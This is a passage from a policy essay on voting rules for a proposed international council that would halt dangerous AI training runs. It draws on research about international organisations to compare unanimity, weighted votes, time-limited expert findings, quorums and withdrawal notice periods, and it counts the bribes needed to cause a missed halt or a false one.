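This model assumes that members are alike, but on a halt council, Washington and Beijing would know from the start that most findings would be about their own companies. In their closing remarks, Maggi and Morelli expect that states with less to lose from a break-up would receive vetoes, but they do not work this case out. They also suggest expelling defectors as a credible punishment, since the others could carry on without them. That would not work against a host state, because a halt that leaves out the United States or China would stop little.

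### What founders of international organisations chose

In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) collected the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 and sorted them into unanimity, majority voting with equal votes, and weighted voting, in which some members' votes count for more.

Other things equal, dealing with security raised an organisation's estimated probability of choosing unanimity by 48 percentage points. The chance of choosing unanimity fell as the number of founders rose, from roughly even with about five founders to about one in four with 15 and close to zero with more than 40. Having a great power among the founders raised the probability of weighted voting by eight percentage points.

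A halt council would be a large security organisation with at least two great powers, so these patterns conflict in its case. The estimates cannot be added up, because the size figures describe organisations that have no great powers and deal with neither security nor economics. The data also record the rules founders chose but not whether outvoted members later complied or left, so they cannot confirm Maggi and Morelli's explanation. But some founders clearly did accept unanimity to keep a member. The founders of the International Bauxite Association did so because Australia, the only developed country among them, wanted it.

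Formal voting rules matter even when members rarely vote. The International Monetary Fund's rules tell its chairman to "ascertain the sense of the meeting in lieu of a formal vote", which in practice means working out who would win one (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026, *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*). A halt council run this way would leave no record of which members changed sides, and buyers would secure members' support before the meeting.

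Weighted votes are a possible compromise between equality and a veto. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020) finds that the best self-enforcing arrangement among states amounts to weighted voting, with weights that in some cases resemble the distribution of power in the United Nations. Suppose the United States and China had six votes each in the council of 40, every other member had one, and overturning a finding took 38 of the 50 votes. If both powers opposed the true finding and the false one, a missed halt would take 18 bribes and a false halt three. Under equal votes, a missed halt would take 20 and a false halt one.

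The benefit disappears when the two powers disagree. If China supported a false finding against an American company, opponents would have only 35 votes, and the finding would stand without a bribe. The US government would probably notice this before signing.

Malis and colleagues raise a different problem for treaties that rely on experts. In their model, an organisation's staff recommend projects, and a leading state wants projects that serve its political aims. Staff who cannot judge projects well need that state's support to get their recommendations approved, so they favour the projects it wants. More expert staff can convince the other members without the leading state's support, which makes its votes less valuable to it. The leading state prefers to leave if the staff are expert enough, and the other members leave if the staff know too little.

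This would mean that a great power might tolerate a halt council with weak testers but leave one with strong testers. However, in the main version of the model, the leading state does not care about the organisation's public purpose. A host state that feared a false halt, or a rival's dangerous AI model, would want accurate tests. Whether better testers attracted great powers or drove them away would probably depend on which motive was stronger.

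### A provisional finding by experts

Several of these rules can be combined. Suppose a panel of experts issues a finding, which takes effect immediately and lapses after 90 days unless the council renews it. The council can cancel it earlier, but only by a supermajority, and the host state cannot vote on renewal or cancellation. The table shows how many members a vote buyer would have to win over when 39 are eligible.

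| Council vote | To get a missed halt | To get a false halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel early with 30 votes | 21 | 0 |
| Cancel early with 26 votes (two-thirds) | 17 | 4 |
| Renew on day 90 with 20 votes | 11 | 10 |

A two-thirds threshold for cancelling early is better, because the council could not cancel the false finding if 30 votes were required. The buyer of a missed halt would then probably wait for the renewal and buy the votes of 11 members. If somebody persuades the experts not to issue a finding, the council has nothing to vote on, so the treaty would need a second route, such as letting a group of members send the question to another panel.

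The supermajority stops a buyer from cancelling the finding in its first days, while the time limit keeps a false finding from lasting. A short first period also makes compliance easier in Maggi and Morelli's terms, since the host would give up 90 days of training instead of years. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American developer that stopped alone for 90 days would lose less than half its lead.

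The 90 days also allow further testing before governments have to vote. If new results brought support for the true finding to 35 members and cut support for the false one to five, the buyers would need to turn 16 members instead of 11 to block renewal of the true finding, and 15 instead of ten to renew the false one.

Finke warns that a fixed expiry date gives everyone who wants to influence the governments a date to aim for, and that developers could spend the pause preparing to resume. A laboratory could collect data and chips during that time and start a larger run on day 91, unless the finding also covered those preparations.

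A quorum would undo much of the protection. If 27 members had to attend the renewal meeting, the nine eligible opponents of a true finding could make it lapse by staying away and paying four others to do the same. If findings instead stayed in force until a valid meeting took place, supporters of a false finding could prevent that meeting by paying only three members to stay away. Without a quorum, a buyer who relied on absences would have to keep 11 supporters of the true finding at home to leave it one vote short of the 20 that renewal needs.

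Drawing a new panel by lot for each renewal would also work badly. If four bribes gave a 14 per cent chance of ending a true halt in one draw, they would give about a 46 per cent chance over four draws, which take roughly a year, provided the same members stayed bribed. The treaty could draw panels for the early challenge, which happens at most once, and leave renewals to the whole council. A secret ballot would suit renewals better, but frequent votes weaken it because the buyer sees a new total each time and can check whether the count falls after it pays.

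The first halt has to fit within the notice period for leaving the treaty. Finke recommends letting states withdraw on four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build and a state outside the agreement could catch up in that time. A host state that gave notice on the day of a finding would still be bound for the whole 90 days, whereas Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before anyone could judge whether it had met its target. But if the halt were renewed, the host would be free about a month into the renewal. A longer notice period would bind the host for longer, but it would also leave every member more exposed to a rival outside the treaty.

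If Washington and Beijing refused to join on these terms, the treaty could give each a veto over renewals but not over the first 90 days. After day 90, the host could then block a warranted halt without buying any votes. But no government could stop the first pause alone, and the host would have to cast its veto after the new test results had come in. The members could drop the veto later. Maggi and Morelli's model allows organisations to move from unanimity to majority voting as they grow, and the two point out that the European Union has done so in several areas. But Washington and Beijing would have to agree to give up the veto, and AI may advance faster than they come to trust each other.
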